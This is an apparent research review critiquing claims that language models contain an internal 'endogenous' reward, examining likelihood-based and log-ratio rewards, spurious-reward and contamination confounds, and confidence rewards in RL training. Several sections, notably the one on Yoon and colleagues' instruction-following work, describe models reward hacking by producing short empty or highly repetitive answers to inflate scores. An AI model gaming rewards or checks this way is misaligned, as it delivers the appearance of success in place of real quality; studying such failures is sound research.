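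The task also matters. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the same kind of power distribution five years before Karan and Du, and discarded the samples above the turning point, but their method still did worse than ordinary token-by-token methods. Karan and Du got large gains on maths and programming, with newer models. A maths problem has few correct answers, and learning to predict worked solutions may teach a model which steps are valid. The most probable continuation of a story is often just the most predictable, because there is no correct one.

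Newer models still have the problem to some extent, as the repetitive endings in the AIME tests on Qwen3-4B-Base showed. Zhou and Li tested discounted log-likelihood as a version of EndoRM. On preferences, it did better than chance but worse than the trained reward models.

### Preference-tuned models without their reference

Lambert and colleagues made a larger comparison using fourteen models trained with DPO, whose implicit reward subtracts a reference model's log-likelihood from the trained model's own. They scored each model with and without the reference on RewardBench, which pairs better and worse responses in chat, safety and reasoning. Its "hard" chat pairs include trick questions and answers to a slightly different instruction.

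Without the reference, the score is the trained model's own likelihood, which ranks responses as that model's unweighted endogenous reward would. This is close to the control missing from Li and colleagues' experiments. Five of the fourteen models show the pattern:

| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Change in hard chat | Change in safety | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
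| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |

In all fourteen models, removing the reference lowered the average by 4.5 to 18.0 points, to between 59.6% and 66.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Length probably doesn't explain the drop, because Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the better response is usually of similar length or shorter. The drop also occurred in models already trained on preferences, so preference training doesn't by itself make likelihood a good reward.

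Qwen's chat models are a partial exception. Removing the reference model raised their scores on ordinary chat by 25 to 36 points. But Lambert and colleagues note that Qwen's documentation doesn't identify the reference model used in training, so they may have subtracted the wrong one.

On reasoning pairs, accuracy rose for eleven of the fourteen models and never fell by more than 1.6 points. Many of these pairs consist of a correct program and a copy with a bug, which often differ in only one or two tokens. Everything before the bug has the same likelihood in both versions and cancels, and neither length nor wording interferes with the comparison. A refusal and a harmful answer share almost no text, so comparing them depends heavily on how common each kind of text is.

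Likelihood therefore seems to be useful for detecting an error in otherwise identical text but much less useful for comparing responses that differ in many ways, and a general reward model has to do both.

### What would show a separate evaluation

To show that a model contains a reward model and doesn't merely assign probabilities, researchers would need to find an evaluation inside it that sometimes disagrees with likelihood and is usually right when it does. They should test a model that has had no instruction tuning or preference training, using pairs of responses that are similar in length and that people or programs have already judged. A second score, computed from the same model, would then have to pick the better response more often than chance in the pairs where it contradicts likelihood.

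The generative verifier is an obvious candidate for a reward that captures more than likelihood, because it scores the model's verdict on an answer rather than the answer's probability. In Zhou and Li's test, it beat the discounted log-likelihood from the same model by 5.5 points. If the two methods disagreed on 30% of pairs, the verifier would have been right on about 59% of them.

That is promising, but the model had already learned preferences, and the discount put the log-likelihood at a disadvantage. A fair test would repeat the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, with the total and average log-likelihoods as baselines.

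Another candidate is a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from a network's internal activations. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it might learn to predict quality from them instead of finding an assessment of quality already encoded in the network. Training it on one subject and testing it on a very different one would reduce that risk.

If either method beat likelihood on such a model, it would support the idea in Li and colleagues' title that language models contain a general reward model, but not their formula, which doesn't extract that evaluation. The formula would improve on likelihood only if the soft values were more accurate than log-probabilities computed with the same weights.

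## Training a model on its own likelihood reward

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward than ranking finished answers. Li and colleagues report one training run, in which a model's scores rose on five sets of maths problems. They present the run as a test of Theorem 2, their claim that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward corrects the errors of imitation.

### How the run worked

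The run used two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model the Qwen Team trained specially for mathematics. One copy stayed frozen and acted as the reward model. The other wrote several answers to each problem from the MATH dataset, and the frozen copy scored them. An update then made the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, without any check on whether they were correct. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, and no answer could exceed 1,024 tokens.

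Li and colleagues cite the paper that introduced GRPO for their algorithm. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score −12, −14, −18 and −20. Their average is −16 and their standard deviation is about 3.2, so their weights in the update are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The prompt's soft value adds the same amount to all four rewards, so it cancels. The scale of the rewards also cancels, so the weights would be the same if the gaps between the scores shrank proportionally to hundredths of a point.

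The run used the same discount as the Multifaceted-Bench test, which puts nearly all the weight on the first 60 tokens. Two solutions that begin alike but end with different numbers would therefore get almost the same reward. Anything the model learned came from how the frozen copy scored the openings of solutions.

Average accuracy on the five tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Over a third of the total gain came from Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems. Accuracy there rose from 12.1% to 22.8%, or from 33 correct answers to 62. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 1.4 points, less than half a problem out of 30.

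Li and colleagues also show the model's answers to one problem before and after this training. The problem is to find the smallest positive *a* for which all the roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 are real. Before training, the model set up the algebra, then wrote Python programs, made up their output and never reached an answer. After training, it factored the polynomial and correctly answered 3.

In one respect, this is a better test of their theory than the benchmarks, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B has had no preference training. But they compare the trained model only with the untrained one. They report no runs with true rewards, random rewards or plain log-likelihood, no results for a second model family, and no scores from different points in training. They also don't report the gain by answer length, although Theorem 2 is about errors that accumulate with length.

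### The untrained model without its chat template

Li and colleagues tested both versions of the model with the official chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A model that has only been through pre-training may handle this format badly. Three months earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had tested the same untrained model on the same five benchmarks without a template. Their results are in the last column:

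| Test | Untrained, with template | Trained, with template | Untrained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 | 38.2 |

(The paper prints the last AIME score as 0.2, but its average implies 20.0.)

Removing the template, without any training, raised the average to within 0.6 points of the trained model's. The comparison isn't exact, because Liu, Chen and colleagues took the most likely token at each step and allowed 3,000 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Their scores for the untrained model with the template also differ, and it averaged only 26.5% in the earlier tests. Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss, because removing the template in those tests raised the Minerva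 score from 9.9% to 21.3%, and Li and colleagues found their largest gain on Minerva.

The simplest explanation is that training mostly taught the model to work with the template. A reward concentrated on the first 60 tokens could well do that, since a model settles into a format at the start of its response. Sampling settings also matter. Karan and Du got 69.0% on MATH-500 from the same untrained model just by lowering the temperature.

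The problem is common in this literature. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including three on rewards from a model's own confidence. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developers or standardised evaluations had found. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a proper test.

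### Random rewards also raise the score

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as the endogenous reward paper, gives a second reason for caution. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. The first version of the paper, which Chandak and colleagues quote, also lists gains of 16.4 points from rewarding only the right format and 24.6 points from rewarding wrong answers.

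Shao and colleagues trace the change under random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that ignores further pushes once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value. Without clipping, random rewards should push each token up as often as down, so that nothing changes on average. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token that starts at 50% can move between 40% and 60% before clipping takes effect. For a token that starts at 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, clipping can limit how far this token falls but not how far it rises, so tokens that were already likely tend to become likelier.

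Random rewards therefore act as a weak and accidental likelihood reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solutions as Python code that it never runs, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards raised the frequency of these code solutions from 65% to over 90%. In the one example that Li and colleagues print, the model switches from code to algebra instead. Counting the answers with code before and after their training run would show whether code became more common overall.

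The effect depends heavily on the model. Spurious rewards that helped Qwen models often gave no gain on Llama 3 or OLMo 2. The ICML 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. For the endogenous reward, that control would show whether the frozen copy's scores add anything to the effect GRPO has on this model even with spurious rewards. Comparing the gains of 21.4 and 4.4 points on MATH-500 can't show this, because the two experiments differ in their prompts and starting scores.

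### Test questions the model had seen

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that Qwen improves under random rewards because it had memorised the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, 42.2% of AMC problems and 20.0% of AIME 2024 problems. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 3.8% of MATH-500 problems and none of the AMC or AIME 2024 problems. Qwen also reproduced none of the problems in AIME 2025 and a recent edition of LiveMathBench, which it is unlikely to have seen.

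This weakens three of the five results in the endogenous reward run, because training could have made memorised solutions easier to retrieve. It doesn't explain the largest gain, which was on Minerva, because Qwen could complete only 0.4% of those problems. But removing the template made a large difference on Minerva, so the template could explain that gain and memorisation the other three. Wu and colleagues did not check OlympiadBench, where the untrained model without a template already outscored the trained one.

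To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with random numbers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems of five and ten steps. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that the gains from spurious rewards come mainly from contamination rather than from the model's mathematical strength.

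The second half of that conclusion is less secure, because a habit that helps with long decimal arithmetic may not help with competition maths. *Spurious Rewards* and *Reasoning or Memorization?* could both be partly right if random rewards strengthen useful habits on some problems and recall on others.

Later papers have not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation, hypothesising that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. It also notes that its training problems do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but this only partly answers the objection, because the model could still have memorised the test problems.

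An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) is harder to explain by memory alone. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts of random tokens, so there was no problem to solve or recall. When a short instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning was added, accuracy differed sharply from training on the random tokens alone. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper, the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates reinforce it.

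*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on noisy rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It adds that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025, and warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. All five benchmarks that Li and colleagues used are older than AIME 2025, so it would be worth adding to a repeat of their run.

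Their run shows that a model can train on this reward and get better at answering maths questions in the official template, which could be useful to someone with no labelled data. It doesn't show that the frozen copy recognised good mathematics, because a better fit to the template, recall of the test questions or GRPO's own bias could have produced the same gain. It also isn't evidence that training corrected the compounding errors described in Theorem 2, because they didn't measure those errors separately from others.

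### Rewards for being confident

Several methods closely related to the endogenous reward have a longer experimental record. They reward a model for being confident, on the assumption that confident answers are more often correct, but differ in how they measure confidence.

The simplest measure is the log-likelihood of the answer, averaged over its tokens. This is the likelihood reward under another name, although papers on the subject often call it "trajectory-level entropy". Token-level entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each position, and training rewards low values. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from treating every token in the vocabulary as equally likely:

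self-certainty = average over positions of KL(uniform distribution ‖ model's distribution)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and at one position the model assigns them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. The log-likelihood is −0.02 if the model chooses the first token and −4.6 if it chooses the second. The entropy is 0.11 and the self-certainty is 1.98 whichever token it chooses. Rewarding log-likelihood therefore favors likely tokens, while rewarding low entropy or high self-certainty favors reaching positions where the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

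*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents Intuitor, which replaces the usual reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Confidence methods like this one usually score answers with the model being trained, so the scoring changes as the model does, whereas the endogenous reward comes from a frozen copy. When the scorer changes with the model, each update makes the model more confident in answers to which it already assigns high probability and so raises their reward, much as repeated rounds of sharpening do.

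*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three measures with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Accuracy generally rose for about the first 20 updates, of 128 problems each, and then declined. Some runs collapsed, with a sudden drop in answer length. Instruction-tuned models gained little even at the start. Qwen2.5-Math was the exception and kept improving throughout training. Li and colleagues tested their reward on a model from that family and gave no learning curve, so readers can't tell whether its accuracy would also have declined.

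The same paper also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 by whether the answer was right and whether its format was right:

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(For 40 updates, the printed total is 235 right answers, but the separate counts add up to 261. The totals for right and wrong answers appear to have changed places.)

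After 20 updates, a grader that required the right format would have counted 28 more correct answers, but the model had two fewer when format was ignored. All of the apparent gain came from putting answers in the required format, and after that the model's mathematics got worse. *No Free Lunch* links the decline to a loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the places where a model reconsiders. Rewarding a model for certainty can discourage it from reconsidering.

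He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, ran a larger comparison on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tested the three measures above as well as the plain probability of the whole answer and majority voting, which rewards answers that agree with the model's most common one. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat rewards based on the correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, and nearly all settings eventually led to the same decline. Combining the most stable settings delayed the decline to about 1,000 updates.

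He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with average log-likelihood as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training made that answer more probable. Of the three that changed, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

He and colleagues also found that training on one problem can help with another even when the rewarded answers are wrong. They chose six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly incorrect, trained the model on each one alone, and tested it on two others. Both test problems went from wrong to right, which they take as evidence that sharpening carries over between problems. But these two problems were not typical. They were the same two that had improved when the model was trained on them directly, and their highest-reward answers were usually right. The result resembles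 the gains from random rewards, in that the training signal held no correct information about the problems that improved.

These experiments do not rule out confidence rewards. He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems avoids collapse, which makes the method suitable for briefly adapting a model to the questions at hand. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces the average self-certainty with votes that compare answers at several levels of certainty, and reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. But all these rewards tend to produce early gains on a model that already behaves reasonably, so an early gain from the endogenous reward would be weak evidence that it is better than the others.

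### Short answers and endless ones

How a likelihood reward fails depends on how it combines the scores of individual tokens. In He and colleagues' comparison, rewarding the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, led to answers that were far too short. Average log-likelihood and average entropy led to repetition.

The two effects of length that distort the ranking of finished answers therefore also affect training. When the reward multiplies probabilities or adds log-probabilities, the model can raise it by leaving out steps. If the reward is an average instead, the model can raise it by adding predictable text, such as repetition.

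Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the clearest measurements of the second failure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. In one version, an answer that met at least one constraint also earned a bonus of up to 0.1 for its average token likelihood. A frozen copy of the original model computed the likelihood from the request alone, without the constraints. Another language model then rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10:

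| Model | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Trained on the checker alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Trained with the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Trained with a limited bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, the typical token's probability rose from about 22% to 51%, while quality fell by half. The text became highly repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 0.713 to 0.177.

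The added length could have raised the average log-probability even if the first 485 tokens were as hard to predict as before. The other 1,192 would need an average of only about −0.35, or a probability of 71% each, to bring the overall average to −0.68. Under a summed reward, the same change would have lowered the total from roughly −730 to −1,140.

The likelihood bonus doesn't account for all of the drop in quality, because training with the checker alone had already reduced it to 2.16. That model had learned to meet the constraints with short answers that had little content. The bonus was meant to prevent this by favouring text that reads like an answer to the request, but it led to a different kind of bad answer. This happened even though the scorer was frozen, as in Li and colleagues' work, and the bonus was small. When every answer in a group satisfies the checker equally well, their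 rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO magnifies that difference when it divides by the standard deviation.

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy, shown in the last row of the table, that gives a fixed bonus only when an answer's likelihood is between two levels. They take these levels from the original model's answers to the request with and without the constraints. An answer above the upper level gets no reward at all. With this reward, quality stayed at its original level and the model met more constraints. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51. Likelihood was therefore useful for keeping answers within a normal range, but maximising it was harmful. This is consistent with the ratings of GPT-2's text, which rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

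Li and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the endogenous reward provides most of the training signal and occasional feedback from people or rules corrects it. The results with the likelihood bonus suggest that such a hybrid should cap the likelihood part of the reward. EndoRM's discount weakens the incentive to write longer or shorter answers, but only because it gives almost no weight to most of a long answer, including any repetition that starts late.

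### When the right answer comes from outside

Some methods also use a model's probabilities but belong in a different category, because they score a text that the model didn't choose. Suppose a problem has a known answer of 12. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to "12". If the reasoning leaves the model 99% sure that the answer is 15, a method that rewards confidence would give a high reward, but this one gives almost none.

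Ordinary text can serve the same purpose as an answer key. In one method that He and colleagues describe, a model reasons before predicting the next piece of a document and is rewarded according to how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the real continuation. If the probability rises from 10% to 60%, the log-probability rises by 1.8. They call such rewards "external" and consider them more promising for long training runs because new documents keep supplying information the model lacks.

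Li and colleagues compare their approach to one of these methods, reinforcement pre-training, and describe their own as more principled. The resemblance is limited. Reinforcement pre-training rewards a prediction for matching the next token in a real document, so a confident mistake gets no reward. The endogenous reward has no such check after training on the corpus ends, so a confident mistake by the frozen copy gets a high score.

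Another of their proposals does bring in outside information. They suggest training a small model on the endogenous reward of a larger one, so that the student writes the answers and the teacher's logits score them. With the plain sum of token rewards and a KL penalty of weight k, the best policy for the student is proportional to

student's probability × (teacher's probability)^(α/k)

If one model, the teacher, supplies the reward for training another, the student, the reward can correct the student's errors, because the teacher may have learned things that the student hasn't. The student would also pick up the teacher's own errors and its bias toward common wordings. Li and colleagues did not test this, though it may be a better use of their reward than training a model on its own scores.

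## Rewards from the difference between two models

Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood corrects many of the faults of a likelihood reward. The log-ratio reward for a response y to a prompt x is

log π₁(y | x) − log π₂(y | x)

where π₂ is a reference model. A rare name or an unusual turn of phrase lowers both log-likelihoods by about the same amount, so it barely affects the difference. What remains is mostly the effect of whatever separates the two models, such as further training or a different prompt. DPO's implicit reward has this form, and subtracting the reference raised average accuracy for all fourteen models that Lambert and colleagues tested.

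In the earlier example of invented answers to why the sky is blue, suppose π₁ is a fine-tuned model and π₂ is the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the probability of each token in the correct explanation from 75% to 80%, lowered it from 23% to 20% in "I don't know", and left it at 95% in the repetitive filler.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-likelihood after fine-tuning | Log-likelihood before | Log-ratio |
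|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 5 | −8.0 | −7.3 | −0.7 |
| A correct explanation | 60 | −13.4 | −17.3 | 3.9 |
| The same explanation with 40 tokens of repetition | 100 | −15.4 | −19.3 | 3.9 |

Total likelihood ranked "I don't know" first, and average likelihood ranked the padded answer first. With the log-ratio, "I don't know" ranks last and the padding adds nothing to the score.

The padding adds nothing to the score only because both models predict it equally well. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of each filler token from 95% to 96%, the 40 extra tokens would add 0.4 points and the padded answer would score higher. When π₁ generates the text, the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to score higher. Subtraction therefore removes the automatic penalty for length but can introduce a mild bonus for it.

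The log-ratio is computed from probabilities, so the arbitrary constants in the logits can't affect it. But it measures a change between two models, whereas Li and colleagues claim to have found a reward inside one pretrained model. Its quality as a reward therefore depends on what caused the change. If fine-tuning taught a model to flatter people, the log-ratio would give flattering responses higher rewards.

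### A fine-tuned model minus its half-trained copy

Jiangnan Li and colleagues use a log-ratio to derive a reward from a set of example answers. They took four models that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned each on 100,000 prompts and answers from Open-Orca, a public dataset with many answers written by other language models. They saved a copy of each model halfway through fine-tuning and at the end. A token's reward is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy.

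Reinforcement learning then starts from the finished model, which writes one answer to each prompt. The update weights each token by the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. This method is called Dense-Path REINFORCE, after a simple, long-established reinforcement-learning algorithm. The method reuses the fine-tuning prompts, so everything it adds to the pretrained model comes from the 100,000 examples.

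Each cell gives the win rates over the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA, in that order, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half:

| Model | Full method | Soft values kept | Halfway copy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6, 62.5, 62.7 | 58.8, 59.3, 59.7 | 49.8, 46.4, 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3, 55.2, 59.8 | 55.0, 52.9, 58.0 | 46.6, 44.9, 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0, 60.7, 59.3 | 53.9, 51.8, 52.3 | 44.5, 40.3, 42.7 |
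| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7, 58.9, 66.8 | 63.5, 56.0, 62.2 | 50.6, 48.1, 48.8 |

The full method won 55% to 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, it gained 0.22 to 0.46 points. In all twelve cases, its win rate was higher than those of SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, though the smallest margin was 1.1 percentage points. A judge like GPT-4o may rate longer answers higher, so average answer lengths before and after training would help show how much of the gain came from length.

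Sharpening alone probably doesn't explain the gain. If training had only made likely answers more likely, the advantage over the fine-tuned model should be largest when both models sample at a temperature of 1. It should shrink at lower temperatures, where the fine-tuned model also mostly samples its most likely tokens. On LIMA, the advantage held across temperatures and was slightly smaller at 1.

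Without the halfway copy, the reward is the fine-tuned model's own log-likelihood. With this reward, eleven of the twelve win rates fell below 50%, so training usually made the model worse than it was at the start. All four MT-Bench scores also fell below their starting values. This directly tests a plain likelihood reward on open-ended requests, and the result is bad for the endogenous reward, because its unweighted sum ranks responses in the same order as log-likelihood does. Jiangnan Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference for short answers that summing log-probabilities creates.

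Their theory also doesn't explain this result. Their equivalence proof makes the log-likelihood a valid reward, but the reward that worked subtracts a second log-likelihood that doesn't appear in the proof. The subtraction changes which response scores highest, so it isn't reward shaping. Their bound on the reward's error doesn't apply either, because its convexity condition excludes this case.

They offer one more guarantee. If training raises the log-ratio reward by m, it raises the true reward by at least

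m − 2He

where H is the number of tokens and e is the largest gap between the two rewards for any token. Suppose the true reward is the one their proof recovers, with log-probabilities as the logits. The gap for a token is then the size of its log-probability under the halfway copy. A single possible token with a probability of 1% makes e at least 4.6, and for a 500-token answer the guarantee subtracts about 4,600 points. The case for the halfway copy is therefore experimental.

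Keeping the soft values lowered scores by between 1.8 and 8.9 points. This variant beat the fine-tuned model in all twelve comparisons. If its printed formula correctly omits the halfway copy, the variant is the undiscounted endogenous reward, and those wins would be strong evidence for that reward.

This is hard to reconcile with the last column, though. Undiscounted soft values don't change the average direction of the updates, so without the halfway copy, the soft-value variant should have done about as badly as plain log-likelihood, but it scored 7.9 to 13.7 points higher. More likely, the experiment kept the halfway copy and the formula leaves it out. The cancellation could also fail if the program handled the last token differently. Rerunning the soft-value variant with and without the halfway copy would settle this.

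A copy saved about halfway through fine-tuning worked best. Jiangnan Li and colleagues suggest that an earlier copy inflates the rewards and makes them noisier, while a later one is too similar to the finished model to give a clear signal. Discounting, which EndoRM relies on, lowered the win rates and hurt weaker models such as Mistral-7B most.

### Adding a log-ratio to the likelihood

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, add a log-ratio to the likelihood reward. They work mainly on writing, which has no answer key. They fine-tune a model on good writing to get a "specialist" and call the original model the "generalist". Training with the specialist's log-likelihood as the only reward made the text less varied and more formulaic. They call this failure "triviality bias" and attribute it to the incentive to always write the most likely token.

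If p is a token's probability under the specialist and q its probability under the generalist, the corrected reward (TCER) is

log p + k · (1 − p)^λ · log(p/q), with k = 3 and λ = 2

The factor (1 − p)^λ almost removes the correction for tokens to which the specialist assigns a probability close to 1. A token that fine-tuning raised from 80% to 90% gets a reward of about −0.10, nearly all of it from log p. A token raised from 5% to 20% gets −1.61 + 2.66 = 1.05, so the less predictable token gets the higher reward. A token that stayed at 20% would get −1.61.

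An answer's reward is the average over its tokens, which avoids the pressure to be brief. The writing scores here are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and language models judged the texts:

| Training | LongBench-Write | Literature and arts | Maths average, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths average, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 83.1 | 63.1 | 44.1 | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then likelihood reward | 84.5 | 64.6 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
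| Fine-tuning, then TCER | 86.3 | 67.8 | 50.2 | 33.6 |

Most of the improvement in writing came from fine-tuning on the examples, which added 8.4 points to the model's initial LongBench-Write score of 74.7. TCER added another 3.2 points.

The likelihood reward did better here than in the experiments on instruction following. It even raised accuracy on AIME 2025, from 22.3% to 25.4% for Qwen and from 9.5% to 13.2% for Llama. That test is newer than both models, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gains. Averaging over tokens instead of summing may explain some of the difference from Jiangnan Li and colleagues' results.

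Reference answers may account for some of it too. Wang and colleagues describe their method as needing no external supervision, but for every prompt they add the dataset's answer to the eight that the model writes. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a good reference answer raises the standard for the rest. The likelihood baseline apparently included reference answers too, since its scores are identical to those of TCER with only the correction removed. The reference answers made little difference on writing. Without them, TCER still scored 85.7 on LongBench-Write and did slightly better on two of the nine writing measures. Wang and colleagues report no such test for maths, where a correct worked solution could matter more.

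They also tested whether the rewards pick out good sentences. Three language models marked the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The likelihood reward averaged −1.11 on these sentences, slightly lower than its −1.08 on the others. TCER averaged −0.80 on the marked sentences, higher than its −0.93 on the others. When each reward was used to select as many sentences per text as the models had marked, likelihood found 20.7% of the marked sentences and TCER found 35.8%.

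In another experiment, Wang and colleagues dropped log p and trained on the correction alone. The LongBench-Write score fell to 76.2, and all nine writing scores were below the fine-tuned model's. This seems to contradict the results of Dense-Path REINFORCE, where Jiangnan Li and colleagues found that the log-ratio worked on its own but likelihood did not.

The rewards differ in ways that could explain this. TCER's correction gives almost no credit for confident tokens, which may include most of those that keep a text grammatical. Its reference is the model before any fine-tuning, whereas Dense-Path REINFORCE uses a half-trained copy that is already competent at the task. How well a log-ratio works as a reward can therefore depend on the reference model and how the tokens are weighted.

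### Verified solutions as the second model

*LC-ERD* builds its second model from the first model's own correct answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and a verifier discards the wrong ones. The method then combines the logits from the remaining solutions, with more weight on those that the model found likelier. This gives a new distribution over next tokens, which the paper calls "latent logic expertise". The reward for a token that leads from state s to state s' is

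α log π_base(token) + β · (D(s) − γD(s')), with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.95

D is the KL divergence between the model being trained and the new distribution. A token gets a bonus if it leads to a state where the model matches the verified solutions more closely.

*LC-ERD* starts from the endogenous reward and applies a correction that subtracts exactly the soft values the endogenous reward adds. Its final formula therefore contains only the log-likelihood and a consistency bonus.

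The bonus is a form of reward shaping, so with a fixed potential it can't make a correct but unlikely solution worth more than a likely wrong one. The method can learn what is correct more directly from a separate term in the training loss, which pulls the model's logits towards those of the verified solutions. Both parts seem to help. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy on hard problems from the MATH dataset by 6.8 points, and removing the distribution built from verified solutions lowered it by 4.0 points.

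On those problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 46.2% at the start, 53.9% after training with EndoRM and 65.2% after training with *LC-ERD*. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 64.2%, 71.5% and 82.4%. EndoRM's gain is notable because a separate group reported it. *LC-ERD*'s lead over EndoRM is weaker evidence for its reward formula, because the new information *LC-ERD* uses comes from a verifier or an answer key, which EndoRM doesn't use. The paper also reports a "logic consistency score" of 91.2 for *LC-ERD* and 62.4 for EndoRM, but this score measures agreement with the distribution that *LC-ERD* trains the model to match.

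The paper reports a gain of 18.1 points on the hardest MATH problems in its text, but 19.6 in its table.

### One model with two prompts

The two models in a log-ratio can be the same model given different prompts. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) define the reward for a response as its log-likelihood when the model is told to follow strict ethical guidelines, minus its log-likelihood when the model is told it can produce any content regardless of ethics.

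This solves a problem with adding an instruction to a likelihood reward. In the earlier example, response B fit the instruction better, but response A scored higher only because its log-likelihood was already 6 points higher without the instruction. Subtracting each response's log-likelihood without the instruction puts B ahead by 3.9 points. Subtracting the log-likelihood under an opposite prompt removes A's advantage in the same way, and the reward then measures which of the two prompts the response fits better.

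Of all the log-ratio methods, this comes closest to finding a reward inside one model. The standard comes from the person who writes the prompts, and the model supplies its knowledge of what kind of text meets that standard. But the reward didn't work on text from elsewhere. This table shows how often it agreed with people about which of two responses was better, compared with asking the same model directly:

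| Model and method | Pairs the model wrote | Pairs from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, opposite prompts | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked directly | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, opposite prompts | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, asked directly | 60.6% | 53.9% |

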